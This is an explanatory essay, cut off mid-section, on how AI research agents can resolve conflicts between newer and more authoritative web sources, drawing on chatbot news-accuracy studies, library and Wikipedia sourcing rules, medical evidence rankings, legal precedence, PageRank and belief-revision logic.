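# How AI research agents should weigh newer sources against more authoritative ones

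## What it means for a newer source to contradict a more trusted one

A research agent is a language model that chooses its own web searches, reads the pages it finds and writes an answer from them. Chatbots with web search work this way, as do the "deep research" tools that spend many minutes on one question. These agents often find two pages that seem to contradict each other, and the newer page is often the less trusted one. Librarians, doctors, lawyers and search engineers faced this problem before language models existed, and they settled on different rules.

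Suppose a two-year-old page on a company's official website names its chief executive. Yesterday, a forum user wrote that this person has resigned. Someone asks a research agent who runs the company.

Suppose a systematic review published in 2022 concluded that a drug works. A systematic review gathers all the trials on a question by a stated method and judges them together. Last week a blogger wrote that the drug does not work, and now someone asks the agent whether it does.

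Most people would want the agent to look into the resignation, but would take the blogger much less seriously. Yet the older page is more authoritative in both cases, so a rule based only on age and authority would treat them alike. Six answers have serious defenders: trust the more authoritative source, trust the newer one, choose based on the kind of question, weigh both by probability, trace the claim to its origin before choosing, or report the disagreement.

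### How an agent gets from question to answer

A language model learns from text gathered up to a cutoff date, so on its own it has no information about later events. Developers get around this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents for the question and the model answers from them as well as from its training. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked commercial chatbots multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories. The chatbots in this comparison got 89–97% right with search switched on and 51–61% with it off.

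The agent starts by writing a search query, and the search engine returns titles, addresses and short extracts, sometimes with dates. The wording of the query can determine which side of a conflict the agent finds. A search for the company's name plus "resigns" will probably find the forum post, while a search for its "leadership team" will find the official page.

Many systems then pass the results through a reranker, a second model that reorders them by how well each seems to answer the question. A reranker usually compares the words of the question with the words of the page. The date and publisher don't affect the order unless engineers also include them in the input. The answering model reads only the top pages, so if the official page ranks third and the forum post thirtieth, it won't detect the conflict.

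Next a tool downloads the chosen pages, strips out menus and layout, and often cuts long pages into passages. The date and the publisher's name are usually at the top of a page, or in code that human readers don't see. The model may therefore receive a passage from the middle that mentions "our chief executive" but doesn't show who wrote it or when. Finally the model writes the answer. It needs today's date for this step too, because otherwise it can't tell what "yesterday" and "current" refer to. Suzgun and colleagues included the date in every question.

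They also had three language models sort the chatbots' 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% the system had failed to find relevant material, and in 32.7% it had found a different source with different details and answered from that. Misreading a correct page accounted for only 3.3%. The three models all agreed on just over half the cases, so the shares are rough, but most of the errors clearly arose before the system began writing its answer. Some of the trouble has nothing to do with judgement, because an agent may not have permission to open the most authoritative page on a question. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none, probably partly because the BBC restricts crawlers, the programs that collect web pages.

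### Authority, reliability and three kinds of date

A source's authority is the standing it gets from its expertise, its official role, or the checking its text has passed. The company's page has authority because of the company's official role, since the company appoints its own chief executive. The review's authority comes from expertise and checking. Reliability is how often a source's claims turn out to be true. Authority suggests reliability but does not guarantee it.

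Even well-known sources can be inaccurate. In 2011, Li, Dong and colleagues collected data from 55 stock-price websites and 38 flight-information websites for *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015). For stocks, they used a vote among five well-known financial sites to decide which values were correct. Google Finance and Bloomberg were both among the five, yet Google Finance matched the result 94% of the time and Bloomberg 83%. Bloomberg may have scored lower because it defines some statistics, such as earnings per share, differently from the other sites. Accuracy among the flight sites ranged from 43% to 99%.

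People normally judge how recent a source is by its publication date, when the page went up. It also matters when the thing described happened (the event date) and when a crawler or tool fetched the page (the collection date). Confusing these dates leads to bad mistakes. For example, the stock site StockSmart stopped refreshing its data after 1 June 2011. Li and colleagues downloaded its pages every weekday that July, so every copy had a new collection date but old contents, and about 6% of the values were right.

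In the drug case, too, last week's blog post may rest on a trial from 2015 that the reviewers had already counted, in which case the post is newer than the review but its evidence is older. The company's page went up two years ago and is still on its site. Its contents could be two years out of date, or at most a month if somebody there checks it every month, and the agent can't tell which from the publication date alone.

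### Five reasons why two pages conflict

Li and colleagues also examined why their websites disagreed. They picked 25 data items for stocks and 25 for flights, some at random and some because the sites gave unusually many different values, and traced the causes by hand. Nearly half of the disagreement came from ambiguity, where sites used one label for different quantities. About 30% came from mistakes and about 20% from out-of-date data, so always taking the newest value would have dealt with only about a fifth of those conflicts. These are database entries from 2011, and the shares among news stories or medical blogs are surely different.

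For a research agent the possible reasons come to five, and they call for different responses.

The world may have changed. The chief executive did resign, and both pages were correct on the day they went up. The agent should give the new answer with the date of the change, and it has no cause to distrust the company's website on other matters. Drugs seldom behave like this, since a pill that lowered blood pressure in 2022 will generally lower it now. (Antibiotics are an exception, because bacteria evolve resistance.)

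The old page may also have been wrong from the start, for example because the reviewers relied on trials whose data turned out to be fabricated. The answer changes here as well, but now the agent has to say that the drug never had good evidence behind it and recheck whatever else it took from that review.

The newer page may be wrong. A forum user may have repeated a rumour, or a blogger may have misread a statistic, in which case the agent should keep the old answer. Errors are common even where people have good reason to be careful. Li and colleagues attributed 56% of the disagreement among flight sites to error. In one of their examples, three sites gave three different scheduled arrival times for the same American Airlines flight.

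Some pages appear to conflict but concern different things. A report of a resignation may be about someone who ran a subsidiary with nearly the same name. A review may find that a drug prevents heart attacks, while a blogger writes about its effect on deaths. Both claims can be true, so the agent should state what each one covers instead of choosing between them. In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Suzgun and James Zou describe asking a chatbot what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%. The chatbot found the widely repeated figure of 10–12% on an English-language industry site and answered 10%. The figures differed in scope and date, so ranking the BBC against an industry site would not have helped much.

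Finally, one page may be a bad copy of another. A newspaper reports that the chief *financial* officer has resigned, and the forum user repeats it as the chief executive. This is also an error, but the agent can check it by opening the original. Copying also makes it risky to count how many sources agree, because threads that repeat one post add no evidence to it. When Li and colleagues took whichever value the largest number of flight sites gave, it was right 86.4% of the time. After they removed the sites that seemed to copy from others, the figure rose to 92.7%.

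### Stale answers and false updates

The statement "she has resigned" looks the same on a forum whether it is a fact, a rumour or a mistake. An agent will therefore sometimes choose wrongly, either by believing a false new report or by keeping an outdated claim from the more trusted source.

A stale answer is one that was once true and no longer is. In 2025, the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Microsoft's Copilot what NATO does. Copilot said that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden was still waiting to join. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, lists the case. Copilot had accurately followed a 2023 CBC story that was correct when published, but Sweden joined in 2024 and brought the membership to 32.

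An agent makes a false update when it changes its answer to match a new claim that is false. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found something close to this in August 2026, when it asked several models about fake content and false claims then circulating online. More than one model gave misinformation, both before and after the charity had written about the claims.

With the same two pages to go on, an agent that is stricter about new claims makes fewer false updates but gives more stale answers, and a laxer one does the reverse. Suppose that in 60 of a hundred cases like the chief executive's, the person really has resigned. An agent that always keeps the official name gives 60 stale answers and no false updates, while one that always follows the forum gives no stale answers and 40 false updates. An agent that waits for a newspaper to confirm the news avoids most of the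 false updates but gives stale answers until the newspaper reports it. To make fewer errors of both kinds, the agent needs more evidence, which usually means another search.

How far an agent should favor the newer source or the more trusted one depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Naming a chief executive who was replaced last week is embarrassing. Telling a patient that a working drug is useless could do lasting harm, and so could recommending a drug that regulators have since withdrawn. A reader who checks the citation may not catch the error, because the cited page supports the answer even when the answer is outdated or false.

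### How often this happens in practice

In October 2025, the EBU and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries had asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in May and June 2025. They rated more than 3,000 answers, including 2,709 to a common set of 30 questions. Of those 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant issue, meaning something that could materially mislead a reader. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing citations or citations that did not support the claim, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%.

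Outdated information was among the most common accuracy problems. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot even gave the date of his death in the same answer. Copilot also described a bird-flu vaccine trial as under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. Gemini treated Donald Trump's re-election as only a possibility, even though the White House page it cited had the correct information, so fetching a current page doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Fast-moving stories caused the most problems. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

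The 20% also covers altered quotations and misread sources, so it is an upper limit on serious stale answers. Gemini raised the sourcing figure considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24%. The journalists asked the assistants to use material from the journalists' own broadcasters where possible, which steers assistants towards authoritative pages and probably makes the study better at exposing stale answers than false updates. The assistants still used some weak sources. ChatGPT relied on a Reddit thread to explain voting in eastern Germany, and Gemini cited another Gemini conversation.

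This was the second round of the research. The BBC ran the first round alone, using answers from December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's sample that had a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures, although the models tested were old by then.

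Newer systems do better on some tests. In February 2026, the best chatbot in Suzgun and colleagues' study answered 95.6% of questions about same-day news correctly, and confusion about time accounted for only 1.8% of all errors. But the questions were multiple-choice, and accuracy across the chatbots dropped by 16–17 percentage points in a one-day comparison without answer options. The questions were also about details from that day's stories, so older pages would seldom contain a conflicting answer.

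Voting rules are a harder test because deadlines change and last year's pages stay online. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the American broadcaster NPR, researchers found in October 2026 that 13.9% of answers to questions about how and when to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

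*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots on deliberately false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

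## The case for trusting the more authoritative source

People who hold this view think a claim that experts or editors have checked should stand until a source of similar authority replaces it. They don't think older pages are better, and they would accept a 2026 systematic review in place of the 2022 review of the drug at once, but not last week's blog post.

People who favor the more authoritative source argue mainly that checking takes time. A reporter has to find a second witness, a referee has to rework the statistics, and a review team has to track down every trial. Nobody has done this yet for a claim that appeared an hour ago, so the newest pages are usually the least checked. According to Macmillan's *When Was the Source Published?*, part of a college writing guide, new information usually appears first in web posts, broadcasts and newspapers, which may not leave time for careful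 thought, and reaches scholarly articles and books later. Wikipedia's page on letting the dust settle says that early news reports may concentrate on one popular view until better sources have checked the originals. Even the most reliable outlets make mistakes about breaking news, according to Wikipedia's essay on not jumping the gun. A newspaper's reputation depends on its checks, which it may not have finished in the first hours of a story.

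New pages are also very easy to publish, so an agent that always follows the latest one will repeat whatever the last person to post wrote. Someone who wants to plant a false claim needs only a blog, whereas a journal takes years to build its reputation and has a lot to lose by printing something false.

Finally, critics attack true claims as well as false ones. Suppose 95 of 100 careful reviews are right, and bloggers contradict ten of the right ones and four of the five wrong ones. An agent that always believes the bloggers corrects four errors but makes ten new ones, even though the bloggers caught most of the bad reviews.

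### What librarians teach

Many students learn to judge sources with the CRAAP test, a list of questions about currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Manchester Metropolitan University credits it to Sarah Blakeslee of the Meriam Library at California State University, Chico. In the library's handout, *Evaluating Information* (2010), the currency questions cover when the page was posted, whether it has been revised, and whether the topic needs current information. The authority questions cover the publisher and the author's credentials, and the accuracy questions cover whether anyone has reviewed the text and whether another source confirms it.

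In the chief executive's case, the forum post is more current than the company's page but less authoritative. The handout doesn't score or rank its criteria. It leaves their weight to the reader's situation, so a student who applies it faithfully can describe the conflict clearly but not settle it. Two of its questions help a little. One is whether the topic needs current information, which separates the chief executive, who can change overnight, from the drug, which probably works as it did in 2022. The other is whether the information can be confirmed elsewhere, which would lead the student to a third page. Most of the other questions concern the page itself, and researchers have since found that such checklists can mislead students.

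The Association of College and Research Libraries (ACRL), which represents academic librarians in the United States, chose to set out six broad ideas rather than a checklist in its *Framework for Information Literacy for Higher Education* (2015, revised September 2026). One is that authority is "constructed and contextual", meaning that communities decide whom to recognise as an authority and that the kind of authority a reader needs depends on the question. The kinds ACRL lists include subject expertise, societal position, positional authority and lived experience. The company has positional authority and the reviewers have subject expertise. A patient on a forum has lived experience, and may know better than the reviewers what the drug's side effects feel like.

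*It's all relative?* (Baer, 2018) describes a debate in which some librarians worried that this principle makes authority a matter of opinion. ACRL doesn't go that far. It wants students to seek out authoritative sources and notes that people challenge authorities for both legitimate and illegitimate reasons, but it offers no test for telling the two apart. It also advises students to notice whether information is stable or changing, but it gives no rule for choosing between a newer source and a more trusted one when they conflict. The revised text also states that generative AI cannot critically evaluate information. If that were true, an agent could at best apply rankings that people had drawn up. Experiments on how models rank sources can test the claim.

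### Wikipedia's firmer rules

Wikipedia needs more definite rules, because thousands of strangers have to agree on one text. Its guideline on reliable sources treats a publication as more reliable when more people check its facts, legal issues and writing. By this measure, a newspaper with editors and lawyers is more reliable than a forum, regardless of which is newer. The guideline also warns that older sources may be inaccurate, especially in science, because researchers have learned more since.

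Other sources can be too new, and the guideline's examples are breaking news and first reports that claim to overturn a long-standing consensus. For these, editors should wait for secondary sources, meaning accounts by people who took no part in the event or the research. This advice favours a trusted claim over a new one that conflicts with it.

An encyclopedia loses little by leaving out a resignation for a few days, but a research agent usually has to answer now, and if it waits to accept the news, it will give the old name. Wikipedia's editors also warn each other against recentism, or giving the latest events more space than they will deserve in the long run. One essay suggests imagining how an addition will look in ten years. This helps editors decide how much space an event deserves, but not whether a report of it is true. The resignation may deserve only one line in the company's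 history, but a user who asks who runs the company today needs that line.

Wikipedia's sourcing rules are strictest for medicine. Wiki Education's *poor medical sources*, a training page from a charity that helps students write for Wikipedia, tells them to avoid blogs, popular press articles and nearly all papers in medical journals except reviews. Even a top researcher's paper in a top journal is off limits, because its author took part in the research. Wikipedia's full medical guideline says editors shouldn't use a single study to contradict a review's conclusions, and should prefer reviews from about the past five years.

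These rules settle the drug case. The 2022 review is less than five years old, so it stands, and the blog post doesn't count. They are less useful when a large new trial contradicts a review from 2012, because the review is past its preferred age and the trial is the wrong kind of source.

### How medicine ranks evidence

Wikipedia's preference for reviews comes from medicine, where textbooks rank evidence in a pyramid. Systematic reviews of randomised trials are at the top, followed by single randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug. Next are cohort studies, which follow people who did and didn't take the drug, and case-control studies, which compare what sick and healthy people took in the past. Reports on individual patients rank lower still, and expert opinion is at or near the bottom. Each step down leaves more room for something other than the drug to explain the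 result. For example, people who choose to take a drug may be richer or more careful about their health than people who don't.

The evidence pyramid ranks methods, so a famous professor's opinion counts for less than a well-run trial by unknown doctors. It supports trusting a source because its claims have been checked, with little weight given to reputation.

Many guideline panels now use a more flexible system called GRADE. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high certainty rating, and evidence from observational studies starts with a low one. Assessors lower the rating if the studies were open to bias, had inconsistent or imprecise results, or addressed a slightly different question, or if less favourable studies seem to have gone unpublished. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. Publication date is not one of the criteria. A new trial matters because it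 adds data, and reviewers then have to recalculate the combined result. Until they do, a reader can't use the pyramid or GRADE to work out how much to discount the old review.

Ranking sources by method can also put the newer one first. In the 1990s many doctors believed, largely on observational evidence, that hormone therapy protected women from heart disease after menopause. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, found no such protection. Doctors changed their minds because the trial had the stronger design, and it would still have ranked higher if it had been the older study.

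### Why law can decide by rank

When a newer law conflicts with a more authoritative one, courts follow the more authoritative one, a principle called *lex superior derogat legi inferiori*. The later law prevails only if the two have equal rank (*lex posterior*). In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), the US Supreme Court refused to apply part of a 1789 statute because it conflicted with the Constitution, which was older. Likewise, a state law passed today gives way to a conflicting but valid federal statute from 1970.

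Ranking legal sources by authority works because the ranks are public and mostly agreed. Anyone can tell a constitution from a statute and a statute from a city by-law, and a court decides where people still disagree. The web has no such court, and nobody has settled whether a newspaper outranks a trade association or a professor's blog outranks a government press release.

A deeper difference is that authority creates law but not facts. A city by-law that contradicts a national statute is invalid because the council has no power to override the statute. A forum user needs no such power to contradict a company's website correctly. If a user posts that the chief executive resigned yesterday, and she did, the post is true even if official pages still list her in the role.

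The company decides who runs it, so its case is closer to law than the drug's, because medical reviewers can't make a drug work by concluding that it does. But the board's decision determines who runs the company, while the web page only records that decision and may be out of date. An agent can therefore apply the legal rule to things that an authority itself sets, such as a passport fee or a voting deadline, but it still has to find the current version.

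### Calculating authority from links

Since the web has no official ranks, search engineers tried to calculate them. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, published the best-known method, PageRank, in 1998. It treats a link as a vote for the page it leads to, and votes from high-scoring pages count for more. In the version whose scores add up to one, the score of a page *p* is:

PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ PR(*q*)/L(*q*)

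*N* is the number of pages, and *d* is a constant, usually 0.85. The sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, and L(*q*) is the number of links on *q*, so each page's score is divided equally among the pages it links to. PR(*p*) is the share of time a reader would spend on *p* if they followed a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumped to a random page. Each score depends on the others, so the computer starts with equal scores and recalculates them until they barely change.

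Suppose the web has only three pages. The company's page and a newspaper link to each other. The new forum post links to the company's page, and nothing links to the post. The post then gets only the minimum, 0.15/3 = 0.05. The company's page gets 0.05 + 0.85 × (0.4635 + 0.05), or about 0.49, where 0.4635 is the newspaper's score. If the newspaper then adds a link to the post, it splits its vote in two, and the scores change:

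| Page | Before the newspaper links to the post | After |
|---|---|---|
| Company's page | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Newspaper | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Forum post | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The post's score has roughly quadrupled, although its text is the same. It would have risen as much if the newspaper had linked to the post to debunk it, because PageRank counts links regardless of the text around them.

The post started so low because nobody had had time to link to it, and every new page has this handicap. *Learning Recurrent Event Queries for Web Search* (Zhang, Konda and colleagues, 2010) describes a 2010 Google search for EMNLP, an annual conference on language processing. The 2008 conference page came first and the 2010 page came sixth, because the newer page had had less time to gather links and clicks. The paper also cites earlier studies that demonstrated PageRank's bias against new pages, and others that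 proposed remedies. One remedy forecasts a new page's future score from how fast its score is changing. Another promotes some new pages at random so that they can collect links quickly. Zhang and colleagues, who worked at Yahoo, trained a classifier to recognise searches about recurring events, which made up 5–6% of all searches, so that the engine could treat those searches differently.

A defender of authority can accept all of this. The organisers' page for the 2010 conference was the most authoritative source on that conference from the day it went up, even though few pages linked to it yet. PageRank measures authority only roughly, and it is least accurate for new pages. An agent can partly correct for this by considering who published the page, because a new page on a government's website has the government's authority as soon as it is published.

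### Google's instructions to its raters

According to Rijo's *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2026), Google also pays about 16,000 contractors to judge pages. They work from a 182-page manual, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), whose September 2025 edition was still current in October 2026. Google uses the ratings in bulk to test changes to its search engine, and court records show that it also trains its ranking systems on them. No single rating moves a page up or down, but together the ratings can influence which pages reach an agent that relies on Google's results.

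Google's raters score a page separately for quality and for how well it meets the searcher's need. The quality score depends partly on experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust (E-E-A-T). Experience means first-hand acquaintance with the subject, and expertise means knowledge or skill. An authoritative source is known as the place to go on a topic, such as the government's own page for renewing a passport. Trust, meaning that a page is accurate, honest, safe and reliable, matters most, and the other three qualities support it. A scam page gets a low rating because it is untrustworthy, even if its creator is the leading expert on the scam.

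For subjects that could harm people's health, money or safety, standards are higher, and raters should judge a site's reputation by what experts in the field think of it. A page about personal experience of an illness can still rate highly if it is safe and consistent with well-established expert consensus, but the blogger in the drug case would not meet that standard.

Google mostly keeps freshness out of the quality score. A newspaper's archived story can rate high for quality and still be useless to someone who wants today's news. Under the *General Guidelines*, yesterday's page about Los Angeles traffic doesn't meet a searcher's need today, while any accurate page will do for Franklin Roosevelt's date of birth. A rater could therefore score the company's two-year-old page high for quality and low for need, but neither score would show whether the page or the forum post is right.

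For medical topics, the manual tells raters to look for sources that are both authoritative and current. Its good example for an arthritis search is MedlinePlus, a US government site that regularly updates its pages. Its bad example is an article from 2006, with a warning that old medical news can be dangerous. The manual also notes that some websites always show today's date, regardless of when the text last changed, so an agent that trusted the displayed date could mistake old information for new.

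### Where authorities fail

Authoritative sources often update slowly. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses medical evidence, generally checks its health pages at least every three years, and sooner if there is a specific reason such as a safety alert from a regulator (*Keeping our information up-to-date*). Near the end of that period, a patient could be reading advice that newer trials have overturned.

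Some delays come from institutions that resist the evidence. In March 2020 the World Health Organization posted on Twitter that COVID-19 was not airborne, and it didn't clearly call the virus airborne until December 2021. An agent that trusted only the WHO could have given a wrong answer for 21 months.

Defenders reply that their rule never required trusting only one institution. In July 2020, 239 scientists backed an open letter that urged health bodies to recognise airborne spread. These scientists were authoritative too, so an agent looking for a challenge from sources of similar standing would have found one after a little over three months, without believing any anonymous posts. IQWiG's early updates work in the same way, since a regulator's safety alert is both new and authoritative. This reply is good in medicine, where many institutions monitor the same evidence. It is weaker for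 a small company, whose own website may be the only authoritative source on who runs it.

The company may also leave the old name up on purpose, perhaps because it is still negotiating its chief executive's departure. The people with the most authority over a fact often have the strongest interest in how it is presented, and Google tells its raters to be sceptical of what websites say about themselves when there is a clear conflict of interest. A defender of authoritative sources can best answer this by looking for an authority outside the company, such as a stock exchange or regulator to which it must report.

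Authority in one field doesn't carry over to another. The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and then promoted large doses of vitamin C against cancer, which later randomised trials did not support. Google's manual has raters research a site's reputation on the topic of the page, since a good source of funny videos may be a bad source on finance. Wikipedia likewise warns that a reliable publication may be unreliable about something it mentions only in passing. PageRank gives a page the same score whatever the question, and an agent with one fixed list of trusted sites makes the same mistake. Defenders of authority accept this point, but it makes their rule harder to follow, because the agent has to know who the experts are in each field.

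Every correction begins as an unchecked claim, so some people have to investigate before the authorities do. A reporter should follow up a rumour about a chief executive, and a scientist should test a blogger's idea, but someone who only answers questions can wait for their results. Research agents do a little of both jobs, since they can search further before they answer, so simply keeping the old claim is harder to justify for them than for an encyclopedia.

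### What the rule recommends in the two cases

In the chief executive example, the agent should keep the name on the company's page for now and look for a source of similar standing that could replace it, such as a press release, a regulatory filing, or a newspaper report that the company has confirmed. In the United States, companies with publicly traded shares generally have to report a chief executive's departure to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days, so an agent that checks those filings should not stay wrong about such a company for much more than a week. Most private companies have no such duty, so a stale answer about one could last until somebody edits its website. If 60 of 100 such rumours are true, as in the earlier example, an agent that keeps the official name without searching further is wrong more often than right.

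The drug case suits the rule much better. The drug's effect has probably not changed since 2022, the reviewers considered all the trials they could find, and a wrong answer could harm a patient. The agent should first check whether the journal has retracted the review, whether a newer review exists, and whether a regulator has restricted the drug. If it finds none of these, it should answer that the drug works and name the review. If the blog post rests on a large randomised trial that came out after the reviewers finished their search, the agent should read the trial and judge it on its own merits, regardless of who wrote the post. Under the strict form of the rule, the agent still shouldn't change its answer until reviewers have combined the new trial with the old ones, but it can tell the patient that the trial exists.

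## The case for trusting the newer source

A later writer can read everything the earlier one wrote and can also know what has happened since. If a company's two-year-old web page names its chief executive, and a forum post says the chief executive resigned yesterday, the page seems to contradict the post but gives almost no evidence about whether the resignation happened. The page's author may have been careful and well informed, but could not have known what would happen yesterday. Unless someone at the company edited the page overnight, it would look the same this morning whether or not the chief executive had resigned.

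Many pages are also certain to become wrong. For example, every chief executive eventually leaves. If one in eight leaves each year, a page that names the chief executive has about a 77% chance of still being right after two years, 51% after five and 26% after ten. Editors who check the page before publication make it more accurate on that day, but they can't slow this decline.

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with web search, whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, and told it the date was 8 August 2026. The model searched PayPal's own website, got 18 results and opened none of them. It answered yes, citing an old article on the site, but Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. A company's own website is about as authoritative a source on its chief executive as there is, and it led the model to an outdated answer.

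### When a later law replaces an earlier one

When two laws of equal rank conflict, courts follow the later one, a principle known as *lex posterior derogat legi priori*. A parliament elected today has the same powers as one elected ten years ago, so it must be able to replace what the earlier one decided. A 1919 Act on compensation for land declared that conflicting provisions would have no effect, but the Housing Act of 1925 set different terms. In *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934), the English Court of Appeal applied the 1925 Act because no Parliament can stop a later one from changing the law.

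However, a later general law usually leaves an earlier, narrower law in force unless the legislature clearly meant to replace it. A new national speed limit, for example, would not normally cancel an older special limit outside schools. Similarly, this year's web article about a whole class of drugs may not bear on an older review of one of them.

*Lex posterior* works for a company's decisions too. If its board appointed one chief executive in 2024 and another in 2026, the second decision stands, and an agent that finds both announcements should follow the newer one. But the principle applies only when both texts come from bodies with the power to decide, and a forum user can't appoint or remove a chief executive.

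### A logic that puts new information first

Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson studied how legal codes change, then joined Peter Gärdenfors to write a general theory of how beliefs should change. Their 1985 theory is called AGM, after their initials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), it still forms the core of the field.

AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, *K*, that includes everything that follows from them. When a new sentence *p* arrives, the person revises *K* into a new set, *K* \* *p*. The theory's Success postulate requires *p* to be in the new set, even if the person has to give up firmly held beliefs that conflict with it.

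Suppose an agent believes that the woman on the company's page is the chief executive, and also that nobody who has resigned is still chief executive. It follows that she has not resigned. If the agent now has to accept that she has, AGM prescribes two steps:

*K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ not-*p*) + *p*

In the first step, written ÷, the agent gives up the belief that she has not resigned. To stop that belief from following again, it must also drop either the belief that she is chief executive or the general rule about people who resign. Gärdenfors proposed keeping whichever belief is more *entrenched*, meaning more useful for explaining and discovering things, so here the agent keeps the general rule. In the second step, written +, the agent adds the new sentence and everything that follows from it.

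Success is the most controversial of the basic postulates. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, describe it as the rule that a person "believes the last thing she learns", and argue that this is reasonable only if she has already accepted what she learned. They imagine a scientist who believes heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the Tower of Pisa and sees them land together. She probably won't abandon her theory after one trial, but she might after several.

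Similarly, a research agent that opens a web page might observe that a forum user *wrote* that the chief executive resigned. The agent can safely believe that the user wrote this, but AGM has no rule for deciding whether the chief executive did resign.

AGM also supports newer pages less than it first seems to, because "new" in this theory means newly received. If an agent reads yesterday's forum post first and the two-year-old company page second, Success requires it to believe the company page. Under many theories of repeated revision, when a second sentence contradicts the first, the person should also end up with the same beliefs as if the first had never arrived. An agent that followed this rule literally could reach a different answer if it opened its search results in a different order.

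### Learning more about the world, or learning that it has changed

In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) argued that no single set of postulates could cover every case. They distinguished *revision*, which is learning more about a world that has stayed the same, from *update*, which is changing beliefs to match a world that has changed.

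Aravanis (2021) credits them with the field's standard example. Someone knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. In revision, a friend says that there is a book on the table, and the person can conclude that there is no magazine. In update, the friend says instead that somebody has *since put* a book on the table, and the person can't rule out the magazine, because it may have been there already.

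The difference comes from how revision and update treat the possible situations. At the start there are two possibilities, one with only a book and one with only a magazine. Revision rules out the one in which the new sentence is false, so the possibility with only a book remains. Update keeps both and changes each just enough to make the new sentence true. The possibility with only a book stays the same, and the one with only a magazine becomes one with a magazine and a book.

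Accepting that the chief executive has resigned would be an update, because "she was chief executive two years ago" doesn't conflict with "she resigned yesterday". The agent would give up only its assumption that she still had the job, so the newer claim is much easier to believe. Believing the blogger about the drug would be a revision, because the agent would have to conclude that the reviewers had made a mistake.

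Attaching a date to every belief can achieve the same results as belief update, and sometimes better ones. In *Belief Update Revisited* (2007), Lang supposes that on Monday Alice heads a computer science laboratory and Bob heads a mathematics laboratory. On Tuesday someone learns that one of them has resigned, and on Wednesday that Charles now heads mathematics. Most people would conclude that Bob resigned and that Alice still has her job. The common update methods don't yield the conclusion about Alice, because they never use later news to rule out an earlier possibility, but revision with dated sentences does. An agent that records the date of each claim can therefore use a newer page to interpret an older one as well as to replace it.

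Neither method helps the agent decide whether to believe the forum post. Update has its own version of Success, so it also assumes that the new sentence is true.

### Theories that let an agent refuse

Later logicians dropped the assumption that an agent should always accept new information. In *credibility-limited revision*, the agent revises its beliefs as AGM prescribes if the new sentence belongs to a set of credible sentences, and otherwise changes nothing. In Makinson's *screened revision*, the agent rejects anything that contradicts a protected set of core beliefs. Eduardo Fermé proposed a similar theory in his thesis and joked in the preface that even readers who rejected it would support it, by showing how strongly people favour old information.

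Bonanno (2019), in *Credible Information, Allowable Information and Belief Revision*, adds a middle option between accepting new information and rejecting it. His example of information to reject is the false report from 2016 that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump. He also describes a detective who has ruled out a suspect because of her good character and then finds evidence against her. The detective should stop believing that she is innocent, without concluding that she is guilty. Bonanno calls such information *allowable*. The person keeps only the beliefs they would hold whether or not they accepted the information, and so suspends judgement on it.

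The forum post fits this description well. It is too weak to show that the chief executive has resigned, but the claim is plausible enough that an agent that has read it should stop treating the old name as settled. These theories assume that the credible information has already been identified, so they don't explain how to identify it. They also sort sentences without regard to who wrote them, so "She has resigned" would get the same treatment on a forum as in the company's press release, unless the agent included the source in the sentence.

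### A formula that favours newer pages

Engineers can build a preference for new pages directly into search. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, tested a simple recency prior, which is a bonus that a ranking formula gives to newer documents whatever they say. Each document gets this score:

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × 0.5^(age/*h*)

A small model turns the query and the document into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and similarity is how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Age is in days, and the half-life, *h*, is how long the recency score takes to halve. Grofsky's default is 14 days, so a brand-new document gets 1 for recency, a 14-day-old one 0.5 and a 28-day-old one 0.25. The weight α, 0.7 by default, sets how much similarity counts.

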